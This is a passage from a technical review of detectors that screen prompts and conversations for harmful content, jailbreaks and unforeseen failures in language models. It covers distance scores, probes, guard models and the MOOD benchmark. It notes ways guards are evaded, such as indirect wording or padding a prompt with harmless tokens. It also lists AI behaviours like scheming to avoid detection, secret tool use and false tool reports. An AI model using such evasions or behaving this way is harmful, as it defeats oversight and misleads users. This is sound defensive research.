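| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, harmless examples only | 0.789 | 71% | 27% |
| JailDAM, contrastive | 0.915 | 93% | 24% |
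| RCS, nearest neighbours | 0.977 | 94% | 10% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis distance | 0.986 | 97% | 15% |

The contrastive version of JailDAM had a much higher AUROC. It was meant to reduce false alarms, but at the thresholds used it reduced them only slightly, while catching many more attacks. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms further but lose some of the extra recall.

The false positive rates of RCS are still too high for a filter that blocks prompts on its own. On the model Qwen2.5-VL, they ranged from 18% to 25%, depending on the layer and version, and often varied by several percentage points between training runs. The RCS paper sets thresholds using held-out inputs from the training sources, and suggests that an operator could instead choose a threshold that flags fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. But that rate may not hold for harmless inputs from new sources, which are the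 problem here, and the main results don't include recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Before RCS subtracts distances, a small network trained on the labelled examples reduces each hidden state from thousands of numbers to 256 and moves harmful and harmless inputs apart. Without this step, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis version fell from 0.986 to 0.950 on LLaVA, and from 0.950 to 0.810 on a third model, InternVL3. The contrastive score alone therefore ranks inputs well on LLaVA, but much of the performance on InternVL3 depends on the trained network.

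The network is also trained to keep different datasets apart. Omitting this goal lowered the AUROC on LLaVA to 0.924, even though the goal seems likely to encourage dataset shortcuts. This may be because the Mahalanobis version models each dataset as a separate cluster, so it works better when each dataset is compact.

The main comparison shows that harmful examples help a distance score. It doesn't include an ordinary probe trained on the same hidden states, so it doesn't show whether the distance score works better than one trained on the same examples.

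### kNNGuard uses a hundred labelled prompts

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) introduced a contrastive detector that needs labelled examples but no training. Its standard version compares each new prompt with a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts. The detector puts an instruction before every prompt telling the language model to classify it, so the hidden states may already contain some of the model's own judgement.

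Ronchetti describes the procedure in detail. In each of nine layers, kNNGuard finds the 13 examples whose hidden states are closest to that of the new prompt's last token. These neighbours vote, and closer ones count for more:

s = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the cosine distance to the i-th neighbour, and yᵢ is 1 if that neighbour is unsafe and 0 if safe. kNNGuard averages the nine scores, giving more weight to layers where the safe and unsafe examples are further apart. A sentence encoder provides another score from the same kind of vote. kNNGuard uses whichever score is further from 0.5, or a blend if they are about equally far.

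If eight neighbours are unsafe, each at a distance of 0.5, and five are safe, each at 0.4, the score is 16 / (16 + 12.5), or about 0.56. If all the distances double, the score is still 0.56. A prompt's overall distance from the examples doesn't affect the score as long as the relative distances stay the same.

*kNNGuard* (2026), an article by Mindgard, the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports that building the bank took about eight seconds. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.4% across six kinds of task. Scores were between 95% and 99% on two coding tasks and one medical task, but these mainly tested whether kNNGuard could keep an assistant on its subject. The other three tasks covered unsafe prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injections, and their F1 scores averaged about 77% if the overall figure is a simple average.

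Ronchetti's audit found that unusual length caused problems for kNNGuard even though it has harmful examples to compare prompts with. The table gives the AUROC of the hidden-state score on a content moderation dataset, averaged over two models.

| Examples in the bank | Prompts up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts only | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
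| Separate banks for short and long prompts | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.722 |

When the bank held only short examples, the method ranked long prompts little better than chance. All the examples are probably so far from a long prompt that small, irrelevant differences determine which are nearest. A second bank with longer examples improved the ranking substantially, though not completely. Scoring the hidden state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the AUROC on the longest prompts to 0.828.

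Mixing short and long examples in one bank of the same total size also helped with long prompts. On short prompts, however, the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.791 in one model and from 0.746 to 0.700 in the other.

The sentence encoder did better than the hidden states on the longest prompts, with an AUROC of 0.785 using the short bank, although it read only the first 256 tokens. This limit cut every prompt to the length of the examples. The truncation worked because the harmful content in this dataset usually ran through the whole prompt, but an attacker could get past the encoder by starting a prompt with 256 harmless tokens.

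### Harms unlike the examples

Contrastive detectors need labelled harmful examples, but these don't have to include every type of attack. RCS caught most of the attacks in its main test, even though its labelled examples included none of the same type. But its accuracy was only 11.2% on SafeMTData, a collection of attacks that begin with innocent-looking requests and become more harmful over several messages, when it had no examples of such attacks.

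Adding five to ten examples largely fixed this, and performance on the original test stayed reliable. But the added examples came from the same dataset as the test attacks, so RCS may have learned that dataset's style. Checking this would require harmless conversations of the same form, and the RCS team describe none in this test.

They explain the quick improvement with a formula for the number of examples required. The formula contains an unknown constant, which they estimated from the results, so it couldn't have predicted that five to ten would be enough. An operator also has to discover a new kind of attack before adding examples of it.

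The SafeMTData attacks resemble harmless prompts, so a one-class detector would probably miss them too. The two approaches differ more on harmful prompts that are unlike anything in either set. Suppose a new kind of harmful prompt appears in the model with 1,000 numbers. Its first number varies around 0, as in harmless prompts, but the prompt lies 20 standard deviations from the mean along some other axis. The Mahalanobis distance from the harmless prompts flags almost all of these prompts, while the contrastive score with squared distances flags 1% of them. Each detector flagged the harmless Welsh prompts at the same rate.

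## What does a classifier trained on labelled harm see that distance does not?

The detectors in the previous section used harmful examples to measure a second distance. A supervised classifier uses them to work out which features of a prompt should count at all. The simplest case is the linear probe from the first section, which outputs p = σ(w·h + b) for a hidden state h. Training usually starts with every weight at zero and goes through labelled examples, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. After each example, it changes the weights by

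w ← w + η (y − p) h

where η is a small step size. At the start, p is ½ for every prompt, so a harmful example pushes the weights towards its own vector and a harmless one pushes them away. With equal numbers of both, the weights first point from the harmless mean to the harmful mean. Later, p gets close to y for the easy examples, which then hardly affect the weights, and the examples that the probe still gets wrong do most of the work.

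Features that are equally common in harmful and harmless examples roughly cancel out in training. If 2% of the examples in each group are in Welsh, their effects on the language weight roughly balance, and it stays near zero however far Welsh prompts lie from English ones. If only harmless examples are in Welsh, the weight turns negative, and the probe treats Welsh as evidence that a prompt is harmless.

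With few examples, the cancellation is imperfect. In the earlier model with 1,000 numbers per prompt, suppose that the weights are simply the difference between the means of n harmful and n harmless examples. Sampling error adds noise with a variance of 2/n to each weight. The gap between the two groups, in standard deviations of the probe's score, is then about

d = 16 / √(16 + 2,000/n)

| Labelled examples of each kind | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
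|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 93% |
| Unlimited | 0.998 | 95% |

In the same model, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.60 and a recall of 2.5%, even when computed with perfect knowledge of the harmless prompts. A classifier trained on only ten labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts does better.

The classifier also flags far fewer unusual harmless prompts. When it is trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts, its weight on the language axis is a random error of about 0.14. This error shifts the score of a Welsh prompt 20 units out by about half a standard deviation. The false positive rate for Welsh prompts is then roughly 3% if the shift is up or 0.3% if it is down, whereas distance flagged nearly all the harmless Welsh prompts.

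### Is there one direction for harm?

The model has a single harmful direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. They trained a linear probe for each kind on ten harmful prompts and ten Alpaca instructions, using the outputs of the attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on new prompts from the same sources. A combined detector that took the highest of the 55 scores averaged 65% across the layers on HarmBench and a set of harmless mathematics problems.

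The 55 lists of weights were nearly parallel. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. This direction could represent harmfulness in general, but it may partly separate Alpaca from the harmful dataset, because every probe used Alpaca as its harmless side. Some of the highest-scoring words for employment scams were harmless, such as "website", "say" and "top".

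Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found more variety among kinds of harm. They computed a harm direction for each category of risk by subtracting the mean hidden state of harmless requests from that of harmful ones. In Qwen2-7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other categories. To test whether one category's direction could stand in for another's, they subtracted a direction from the model's hidden states while asking it whether requests from the hate and violence category could cause harm. With the category's own direction, the model answered "No" every time. The direction for adult content had the same effect, but the one for political campaigning produced "No" in only 32% of cases. A probe trained on one kind of harm may therefore miss others, even if all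 harms have something in common.

### The same distance with a second mean

A classifier can work with only a small part of what the model computes. The workshop paper *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabaszcz, 2025) reports that the last token's final hidden state was enough to detect malicious prompts reliably with few false alarms. Classifiers built on the later layers all performed about equally well.

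In a follow-up, *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) add harm labels to the Mahalanobis distance used throughout this report. They compute one distance from the last token's hidden state to the mean of safe examples and another to the mean of harmful examples, using the same covariance matrix for both. Their detector, MLPM, does this in many layers and combines the results with learned weights. They trained it on WildGuardMix and compared it with guard models by F1 score.

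| Classifier | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | XSTest | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPM on Llama-8B | 99.5 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 69.2 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.3 | 70.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 88.5 | 54.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.3 | 69.0 | 82.4 | 68.1 |

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so F1 scores on them depend only on recall. ShieldGemma's F1 of 69.0 on HarmBench corresponds to a recall of about 53%, and MLPM's 99.6 to about 99%. In tests with benign prompts, MLPM flagged about 1%. In tests by Ganguly and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance from safe prompts alone had an AUROC of 0.41 on HarmBench. The two experiments used different vectors and different harmless prompts, so labels may not explain all of this very large gap.

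On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, none of the four classifiers scored much above 70.

### Current guard models on plain requests

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test on plain harmful requests. Karne prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 requests from three collections, including HarmBench. Language models checked that the aim stayed the same across versions, and two people confirmed this on a sample. At its threshold, each detector flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The table gives the share of harmful requests flagged.

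| Detector | Blunt | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 79% | 43% |
| Probe that weights tokens | 99% | 94% | 45% |

The best supervised classifiers catch nearly all bluntly worded harmful requests. T3, which was trained only on safe text, caught 33% to 42% of HarmBench requests at a false positive rate five times as high, though the false positive rates were measured on different sets of harmless prompts.

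The drop for indirect wording matters because the protected model is less likely to refuse such requests. Given eight attempts at each request, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and two automatic graders both found harmful answers to 297 of these. The best guard missed 153 of the 344, and the worst missed 321.

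To find out why, Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's hidden states change when a harmless prompt is reworded from indirect to blunt. He then added this change to the hidden states of indirect harmful requests that Gemma had answered, without changing their text. The share that the guard flagged as unsafe rose from 26% to 96%. Because the change came from harmless prompts, the guard apparently treats blunt wording itself as evidence of harm.

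### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Labels should also help a classifier tell "How do I kill a Python process?" from a threat. In Karne's tests, guard models without further training flagged between 0% and 4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used a harder set of 100 harmless prompts, chosen to match harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8% of them. With either a guard model or a probe in front of it, 26% went unanswered.

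Some newer guards consider both a harmless and a harmful reading of a prompt before giving a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced ARBITER, which writes the best case for each reading and then compares them. This takes more computation than a probe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a successor that makes the comparison in hidden states instead of written text, and reports fewer false alarms than ARBITER on harmless prompts with alarming language.

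Karne's training experiments show how much such results depend on which wording appears under which label. He fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests with different combinations of examples, and each time reset the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate.

| Training examples | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
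| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

The second column covers only requests that Gemma had answered. When all the indirect examples were harmful, the guard began to flag indirect wording in general. Adding harmless prompts in the same three versions largely fixed this, because the wording no longer predicted the label. The Welsh prompts cancelled out for the same reason.

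Adding OR-Bench, the collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, to the original harmful requests instead lowered recall on the indirect requests to 4%. OR-Bench prompts are often indirect and close to harmful subjects, so the guard learned to pass prompts in that style, whether or not they were harmful.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

Guards and the protected model tend to miss the same requests, so an operator would like a detector whose mistakes don't follow the model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues looked for one in the hidden states of three models. A chat program adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the reply begins. The researchers compared the hidden state at the end of the user's text with the one at the last of these added tokens.

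At the end of the user's text, the model's internal representations of requests clustered mostly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token added after that text, they clustered by whether the model answered or refused, so harmful requests that it answered clustered with harmless ones. The directions for harm and refusal had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

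A further experiment tested whether the two directions also have different effects. The model was asked whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For harmless requests, adding the harm direction to the hidden states changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

Latent Guard is a contrastive score based on angles. In each layer, it takes the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden state and the mean hidden state of 100 harmful examples, then subtracts the prompt's similarity to the mean of 100 harmless ones. The score is the average of these differences over all layers. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasively worded jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2-7B, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, but the test didn't compare the two detectors at the same false positive rate.

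### A larger test with matched false alarms

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran the comparison on 15 models with 38 "readers". Each reader is a combination of a classifier, a training set and one of Zhao and colleagues' two positions.

To measure whether a reader follows the decision of the model it reads, they took pairs of models and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the probability that model A's score is higher on a prompt A refused than on one it answered, and π_B the same for model B. They calculated

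Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both models give every prompt the same score, Π is 0, because the prompts that A refused are the ones that B answered. If π_A is 0.6, π_B must be 0.4. Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the user's text and 0.23 at the last added token, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Zhao and colleagues' separation therefore held up across many more models.

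Detection results were less encouraging. Mishra and colleagues tested 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless prompts reworded to look harmful. The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives medians for detectors that read the end of the user's text or only the text itself. All the detectors except Llama Guard 3 were trained on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples.

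| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 36.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on a sentence encoder | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on a sentence encoder | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

The network on hidden states was clearly better than refusal in only two of the 15 models and clearly worse in two others, despite its apparent advantage. A sentence encoder, which has no access to the protected model, did about as well with the same labels. The linear probe's only clear advantage over the encoder on harmful requests was on those with persuasive wording, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the linear classifier on the encoder.

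At the last added token, the version of Latent Guard with 100 examples of each kind caught 43.9%, but there it mostly detects the model's decision to refuse. Across all 38 readers, only those with a Π of at least 0.25 consistently caught more than refusal did. Much of the apparent gain came from replies that Mishra and colleagues had counted as answers because they contained no standard refusal phrase. An audit of 135 such replies found that only 13 gave harmful help.

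The classifiers' one success came when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only alarming but harmless prompts. The linear probe then caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did. But it also flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the models refused 4% of those prompts.

The ranking of detectors could change with more data, because each threshold depends on only about 24 harmless prompts per model. Every reader had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new prompts from the same sources as the training examples, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these limits.

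### A good harm score can rank successful jailbreaks last

All these classifiers learn whether a request is harmful, which is different from whether a particular model will give harmful help. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same prompts. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain and a jailbreak version, and a guard model judged whether each reply was harmful. Their detector was a classifier, trained on harm labels, that reads Llama's attention pattern at a fixed place in the input.

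| | Plain version | Jailbreak version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Harmful requests that got a harmful reply | 5% | 27% |

The detector still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones. But among the 100 harmful jailbreaks, the 27 that worked usually scored lower than the 73 that failed, with an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success. The same was true of the plain requests, though only five of them succeeded. Karne's results suggest this happens because wording that makes a request look less harmful both lowers the detector's score and makes the model less likely to refuse.

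At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the detector blocked 31 of the 73 failed jailbreaks and 4 of the 27 successful ones. This is still better than blocking at random, since it flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts and 14.8% of successful jailbreaks. But successful jailbreaks rose from 27% of all jailbreaks before filtering to 35% of those that got through.

Luo and colleagues then trained a classifier on the same internal features with success as the label. Its AUROC for success was 0.930, and it fell to 0.875 on a family of jailbreaks absent from training and to 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a separate collection. The features already contained information about success, but the first detector, trained on harm labels, had learned to detect something else.

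### The label is somebody's policy

The 55 kinds of harm in Shah and colleagues' study include tax planning, perhaps because the dataset's policy treats personal financial advice as risky. A probe that learns those labels perfectly will flag a question about saving tax. In Mishra and colleagues' test, a request for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent counts as harmful, though annotators could easily disagree about that label. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) notes that "safety" can also cover truthfulness, privacy or translation accuracy, depending on the task.

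Judging replies instead of requests doesn't remove the disagreement. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) judged a reply to a request for bomb instructions not unsafe because it was too vague to help anyone, and called this decision subjective. Luo and colleagues' success labels likewise depend on the standards of the guard model that assigned them.

An operator with a different policy can sometimes change what the classifier counts as harmful without retraining it. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input along with each prompt, and Karne gave it Llama Guard's policy. A detector like MLPM needs new labels, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that about 1,000 examples were enough for it to match the guard models.

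## When does an anomaly score add something to a supervised classifier?

A supervised classifier learns from known kinds of harmful and harmless prompts, so expecting it to recognise a new kind is a mistake, like expecting an anomaly score to recognise harm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. When shown an airplane, it can only answer "cat" or "dog". If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates dogs from cats in the training pictures, the classifier may call it a dog with high confidence.

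Feng and colleagues give a similar example for guard models. In the guard model's training data, an assistant's calls to outside software always succeed, and conversations with such calls are labeled "safe". In a test conversation, a call fails, but the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model labels the conversation safe despite the lie, apparently because it has learned to give that label to conversations with software calls.

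Low confidence isn't a reliable sign of novelty either, because it only shows that an input falls between the known classes. Li and colleagues tested this on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed as familiar, but more than 92% of the pairs from each of two other datasets also passed. One of these datasets uses the same three-way task, so passing its pairs is arguably correct, but the other has a different task and consists of questions matched with possible answers.

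Distance in the classifier's hidden states can fail too, because training only requires a classifier to learn features that separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The dogs got nearly the same vectors as the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537.

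In larger image models, the hidden states often contained useful features, but irrelevant ones obscured them. Keeping only the axes that best revealed a particular foreign collection raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in the example Li and colleagues show, the axes that helped detect one collection made others harder to detect. An "anything else" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes.

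These experiments show that neither tool detects novelty reliably. An anomaly score can still help an operator who already has a classifier if it catches some of the harm that the classifier misses without adding too many false alarms.

### A benchmark that leaves out kinds of harm on purpose

Testing whether an anomaly score adds something requires types of harm that are absent from the classifier's training data. These are hard to find because commercial guard models are trained on huge safety datasets. Mistakes about which types are new can ruin a test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one of the classes treated as new had been in the training data. Correcting this changed the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

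Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from hh-rlhf. A language model wrote the replies after being told how harmful to be, and a second model judged how harmful they actually were. The test data contain 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe conversations of the same type, plus seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out:

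| Kind of failure | What happens | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The assistant answers a disguised harmful request | 583 |
| False tool results | The assistant pretends that a missing tool exists or that a failed call worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | The assistant secretly uses tools against the user's interests | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security holes | 1,998 |
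| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and attempts to avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

In the first four kinds, the prompts differ from those in the training set. In the last three, only the replies are unusual.

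The detectors read whole conversations, including the assistant's replies, so MOOD is a broader test than the prompt screening discussed so far. Of the seven kinds, only jailbreaks involve harm that starts with the user's request. Plain harmful requests mostly count as familiar harm, since hh-rlhf contains many of them.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that the seven kinds were absent from the training set. It found matches in fewer than 1.5% of training conversations for most kinds, but in 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling behaviour. They attribute most of these matches to the checker's errors.

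### How to weight the two scores

A guard model's raw scores are much smaller numbers than Mahalanobis distances, so Feng and colleagues combine them with a weight λ:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · D(x)

The weight on novelty, λ, is set as high as possible without reducing the guard's recall on familiar harm at a 1% false positive rate. Choosing λ this way requires no examples of the new failures.

To see how the sum works with invented numbers, suppose that λ is 0.1, the guard alone flags scores above 1, and the combined detector flags scores above 5.

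| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | −4 | 60 | 2 |
| Familiar and harmful | 4 | 70 | 11 |
| Disguised harmful request | −1 | 80 | 7 |
| Harmless, in an unfamiliar language | −5 | 130 | 8 |

The combined detector catches the disguised request that the guard alone misses. But it also flags the harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language, because that conversation's large distance from the reference set outweighs the guard's very low score.

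### The gain is largest for jailbreaks

The next table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues computed the distance once in the guard model's hidden states and once in those of the Gemma model before guard training.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With distance in the original model | With distance in the guard model |
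|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 50.0% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 37.3% | 47.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| False tool results | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| Average without familiar harm | 31.3% | 32.1% | 38.1% |

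Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight rows, including the one for familiar harm. For the seven unforeseen kinds alone, recall is lower but the gain from distance is slightly larger, at 6.8 percentage points instead of 6.0.

The increase amounts to about four of the 784 conversations for familiar harm and more than 100 of the 583 for jailbreaks. Distance also improved the average by 2.6 to 7.6 points for the other five guard models that Feng and colleagues trained.

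Adding perplexity as well raised the average of all eight rows to 45.7% for Gemma 2 9B. An ensemble of five guard models, which flags a conversation if any model's score is above the threshold, did slightly worse than a single guard. The five models were too similar for their disagreements to be very informative.

Feng and colleagues emphasise that anomaly detection helped more than making the guard model 20 times larger, which is true for the Qwen2.5 models but not for Gemma 2. The smallest Qwen2.5 guard with both anomaly scores averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the largest guard alone. In the Gemma 2 family, the smallest guard with both scores averaged 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the largest guard alone.

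### Labels shaped the space in which distance worked

Nearly all the gain came from measuring distance in the guard model, whose hidden states had already changed during training on labelled harm. In the original model, distance raised the average for the unforeseen kinds of harm by less than one point. Both distances use only safe conversations as the reference set, so the difference comes from the hidden states.

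Guard training might make anomaly scores more useful by removing irrelevant variation. When Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their largest Qwen guard, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. If harmless conversations vary little in other directions, a departure from the line is easier to detect.

But distance from safe conversations also grows along the safe–unsafe direction, towards familiar harm. Part of the gain from adding the anomaly score could therefore come from measuring harm a second time instead of detecting novelty. Researchers could test this by removing that direction from the hidden states before computing the distance.

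Feng and colleagues note that the kinds of failure furthest from the line gained the most in relative terms. In the Qwen guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. In absolute terms, jailbreaks and scheming gained far more than failures involving tools or insecure code.

Once labelled examples have shaped the vectors that represent prompts, a distance score can do almost as well as an ordinary classifier, but it adds little to one on familiar types of harm. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) used labelled examples to move the vectors of harmful and harmless prompts apart, then classified new prompts by their distance to typical examples. Accuracy on WildGuardMix was 94.13%, compared with 94.43% for an ordinary classifier on the same vectors.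 Giving that classifier additional structural features raised its accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points on WildGuardMix and lowered it slightly on WildJailbreak.

Novelty therefore explains only a small part of MOOD's results. The combined detector flagged 1.8% of the insecure code, although nothing like it appeared in training. It flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations in Swahili, a higher rate than for any kind of harm.

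### Other false positive rates

Feng and colleagues also report the average recall at a stricter and a looser threshold. These averages appear to include familiar harm.

| False positive rate on familiar conversations | Guard alone | Guard with distance | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 34.9% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 4.3 |
| 2% | 44.1% | 56.3% | 12.2 |

The 43.1% for the guard with distance differs from the 44.8% in the main results, and Feng and colleagues don't explain why. The discrepancy doesn't affect the general pattern. An operator who can handle very few alarms gains least from the distance, possibly because Feng and colleagues tuned λ for a 1% false positive rate.

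The guard alone at 2% also does almost as well as the guard with distance at 1%. An operator could therefore get a similar improvement by lowering the guard's threshold. Which option is better depends on the harmless conversations each one flags.

### One million conversations

To test how often harmless but unfamiliar conversations are flagged, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe test conversations into Swahili. At the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on familiar conversations, the guard alone flagged none of the translations. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance's reference set lowered that share to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

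Suppose a service handles one million conversations. Of these, 1,000 contain unforeseen harm, divided equally among MOOD's seven kinds. Another 20,000 are harmless and in Swahili, and the other 979,000 are familiar and harmless.

| Detector | Unforeseen harm caught | Familiar conversations flagged | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone, 1% threshold | 313 | 9,790 | 0 |
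| Guard with distance | 381 | 9,790 | 19,680 |
| Guard with distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 381 | 9,790 | 1,520 |
| Guard alone, 2% threshold | 361 to 374 | 19,580 | Not reported |

The range in the last row reflects the missing figure for familiar harm, which must lie between 90.8% and 100%.

Before the Swahili examples are added, using distance catches 68 more harmful conversations but raises 19,680 more false alarms, or about 290 per extra catch. After they are added, it raises 1,520 more false alarms, or about 22 per extra catch. If the lower figure for the guard with distance is correct, distance adds just under 50 catches, and the false alarms per extra catch rise to about 400 before the examples are added and 31 after.

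Lowering the guard's threshold catches 48 to 61 more harmful conversations but adds 9,790 false alarms among familiar conversations, or 160 to 204 per extra catch. Distance is therefore worse than a lower threshold before the fix and much better after it. In this example, the two options produce about the same number of false alarms per extra catch when a little over 1% of all conversations are harmless but still unfamiliar to the detector.

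The fix may also make harmful Swahili conversations harder to detect, but the benchmark can't measure this because MOOD contains none. The guard's 0% false positive rate could mean that it separates harmful from harmless Swahili well, or that it labels all Swahili safe. If it labels all Swahili safe, distance would be the only protection against harmful Swahili conversations, and the 20 harmless examples might remove that protection.

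### When the extra catches are worth the alarms

The example can be turned into a general rule. Let h be the share of conversations with unforeseen harm, and u the share that are harmless but unfamiliar. Adding distance raises recall on the harm by Δr and the share of unfamiliar harmless conversations flagged by Δf. If a catch is worth V and a false alarm costs C, distance is worthwhile when

h · Δr · V > u · Δf · C

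or

V / C > (u · Δf) / (h · Δr)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 290 before the fix and 22 after it. If harmful prompts were ten times rarer, each extra harmful prompt caught would come with more than 220 false alarms even after the fix.

Each part of the formula suggests a condition under which an anomaly score could help. The score raises recall only if some harmful prompts look unusual and the classifier misses them. The share of false alarms falls if the detector can quickly learn to recognize new kinds of harmless prompts. A false alarm does less harm if it leads to a review instead of a refusal, and may do none in a narrow service where off-topic use is unwanted. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

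### The harm must look unusual to the detector

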